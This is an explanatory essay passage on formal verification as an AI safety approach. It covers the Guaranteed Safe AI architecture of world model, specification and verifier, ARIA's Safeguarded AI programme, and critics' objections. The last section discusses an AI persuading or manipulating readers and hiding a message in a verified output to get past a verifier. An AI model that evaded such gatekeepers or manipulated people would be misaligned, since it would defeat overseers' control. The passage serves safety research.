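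Explicit rules also let an investigator see why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has incorrect information about the speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The two cars may behave identically, but only the second exceeds the limit deliberately. They note that German law did not permit speeding even to save a life. A single network that turns images into steering commands has no separate belief or rule to inspect.

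Fisher and colleagues also propose limiting the scope of learning, so that training cannot change what engineers have already verified, and synthesising systems that are correct by construction. In synthesis, a program derives the controller from the specification. The table of safe gaps for the following car is a small example, since the requirement and the model of motion together determine which actions are allowed. A synthesised controller is correct only relative to its model, so synthesis still needs a good model.

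The rules would have to come from regulators. According to Fisher and colleagues, it was not possible in 2020 to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check, and most standards barely covered autonomy and uncertainty, if at all. Researchers have built and verified agent programs for rules layers, but these programs are small. The satellite program, for example, had 35 plans.

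### Modelling the world instead of the AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture with three components: a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which must approve an output before it takes effect.

Suppose an AI system plans the pumping for a reservoir that can hold 100,000 cubic metres of water and now holds 60,000. In the world model, at most 5,000 cubic metres flow in each hour. The AI proposes pumping out 2,000 an hour for the next 12 hours. At worst the reservoir gains 3,000 an hour and ends with 96,000, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a plan to pump at the same rate for 14 hours, because the reservoir could then reach 102,000 and overflow.

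Verifying a plan doesn't require knowing how the AI produced it, so the AI's size and inner workings don't matter. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of the world may be easier to build than a model of the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than the strategy of a strong player. But this has to be judged separately for each domain, and they accept that only experience can settle it.

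They rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a group of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
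| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Proven sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Logical formula in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | Written by AI in parts, all audited by people | Same, guided by the system's internal states |
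| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Each column is a separate scale. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above. The highest level for the world model uses no model, which suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as the fixed range of commands to the tank's valve.

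Engineers can write the world model by hand for a controlled setting, such as an aircraft's control system. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which experts would audit. Another option is Bayesian learning, which keeps many possible theories and weights them by how well they fit the data. The exact calculation is usually too slow, so engineers would have to approximate it.

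Most worlds include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and intelligibly. They propose specifying a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check them all. The reservoir model treats the inflow the same way, limiting it to 5,000 without estimating the probability of any particular amount.

How hard it is to build a world model varies widely among their examples. To verify an AI's translation of a program from C to Rust, the world model has to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Verifying medical advice requires a model of the human body, and verifying a system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate requires a model of the climate.

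### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, set out to put this architecture into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was for theorists to develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs, for a separate organisation to receive £18 million to train AI systems to use these languages, and for other teams to apply the results. Nine teams across the UK received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

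Dalrymple cancelled the £18 million strand in November 2025. He explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

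The new director, Nora Ammann, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper, but she writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one on building world models from abstractions at several scales. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who helped develop the neural abstractions described earlier, lead two others. The aim is a common language for systems that mix software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who also lead projects, wrote an April 2026 paper on combining certificates like V for the parts of a system into one for the whole. The paper is on Ammann's reading list.

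One of the application teams has modelled pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of models. It is working with companies on tools, but ARIA does not report a finished system with a safety guarantee.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because a program's text defines what it can do. It also has a precedent in an earlier US programme, where verified software that included the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital or a city. Such modelling was the more contentious part of the original proposal, and it will now be tested much less.

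### Whether a conservative model is enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain faults in the program but did not cover a broken transistor or the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

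Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar point about world models in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even after proving something relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on listing the specific dangers and asking how each might arise. His objection that networks are far too large to verify is weaker here, since the verifier can check an AI's plan without examining its weights, but it does apply if the AI's output is a large network that will control something.

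The main reply to these critics is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. The reservoir proof likewise needs a correct limit on the inflow rather than a weather forecast. If the limit were wrong and a storm brought 6,000 cubic metres an hour, the reservoir would overflow within the 12 hours that the verifier approved.

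The same argument is meant to answer Dickson's objection about initial conditions. A detailed physical model needs detailed measurements, which Dickson points out are far out of reach for the human body. Google scientists took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes. According to the reply, a conservative model doesn't need such measurements because it can start from a range of possible states.

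Conservative modelling works best for systems that engineers have designed to be stable. In the water tank with the feedback controller, errors shrink at every step, so a rough starting range is enough. In the doubling map, errors double at every step. If the starting point is known to within an interval 0.001 wide, the interval covers the entire range after ten steps, and the model is still sound but rules nothing out. Conservative modelling therefore offers much less for weather, economies or epidemics, unless the claim covers a short period or concerns a quantity that settles down.

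The reply also gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but modelling it with three imaginary springs was good enough for the robot to win matches against people. This shows that a useful abstraction can leave out a lot of physics, but not that the abstraction is sound, since, as the reply acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on its error.

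### Biology and narrower claims

A more basic problem in biology is that much of the mechanism is unknown. Critics often attack Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that machines which make DNA should carry a proof that they cannot produce anything harmful. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation modeled 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells that are more complicated.

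Supporters reply that a proof does not require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which could mean checking each order against a list. Engineers could verify the checking software much as they verify other programs. The proof would then cover every pathogen on the list and no others.

This answers the objection for the narrower claim. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more ambitious example, in which an AI uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a stated limit. Dickson's criticism of that example is fair, and the narrower claim can't replace the more ambitious one, because an AI might design something that is not on any list.

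The wider debate has the same difficulty. Railways and passenger aircraft are good evidence that formal guarantees can work, but guarantees for advanced AI seem urgent because of other kinds of systems.

### What a probabilistic bound requires

Dickson also says supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, now the ARIA programme's science and technology lead, replied that the approach doesn't depend on this, since the specification can permit a small probability of harm. This matches the 2024 paper, which proposes a limit on the probability of failure, with zero as a special case.

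The paper allows for errors in the world model too. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a machine that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, this bound guarantees at least a 99% probability of safety over an hour only if ε is no more than about one in 3.6 million.

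No proof can supply that number. To support it with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 300 hours of operation without a discrepancy, assuming that errors are independent and conditions do not change. This is feasible for a warehouse robot but much harder for an AI that keeps creating new conditions, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to do.

Level 6 verifiers give weaker assurance because they guarantee only that an estimate will approach the right answer as computing time increases. Suppose one scenario in a million leads to disaster. A check of 10,000 random scenarios has about a 99% chance of finding no disasters, and it would then suggest that the risk is zero. Knowing that more computing would eventually reveal the problem is little help to someone who has to decide today.

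Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing world models, since a regulator can challenge a stated limit on rainfall but not one hidden in training data. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a proof can look more certain than a test result even when both depend on the same guess.

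### Matching the proof to the machine

Even a perfect proof is useful only if it describes the machine people are using. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that companies and countries that don't trust one another could check the same proof. Dickson replies that they could check its logic, but they would still have to inspect the machine for hidden changes and manufacturing faults. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine.

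Hardware that reveals tampering would help, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose using it. Ammann treats the problem as open, and writes that existing techniques for keeping computations private and checkable need further work before they can solve it. The programme's director and its critic largely agree on this point.

### People and persuasion

The approach is weakest where the AI affects people by talking to them. Dickson asks how a world model could show that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation. The user might post the answer online or put it in a political speech, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to include. Misinformation is also hard to specify, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

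A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound conservative model of human psychology. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, the verifier must reject every message, because some reader in the model will respond disastrously. If the model limits what readers might do, someone has to justify the limits. A model of pedestrians might limit their walking speed, which people can measure. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a person can be talked into, especially by an AI that is better at persuasion than anyone in the data.

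Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring the AI never to give advice it believes is harmful. The verifier would no longer have to predict the reader's behaviour, but would have to find out what the AI believes, which brings back the problem of understanding a large network.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. But the AI's model might be encoded in its weights in a form nobody could audit. The AI's task is also easier than the verifier's, because to manipulate someone it needs only one message that works on that person, while the verifier has to rule out harm from every message it approves.

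The remaining option is to restrict what the AI may output. An AI that can return only a pumping schedule or a computer program with a proof has little opportunity to persuade anyone, although a schedule could in principle carry a hidden message. The commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would fit such restrictions. Pumping water and writing verified software would fit, but teaching, negotiating and most medical conversations would not.
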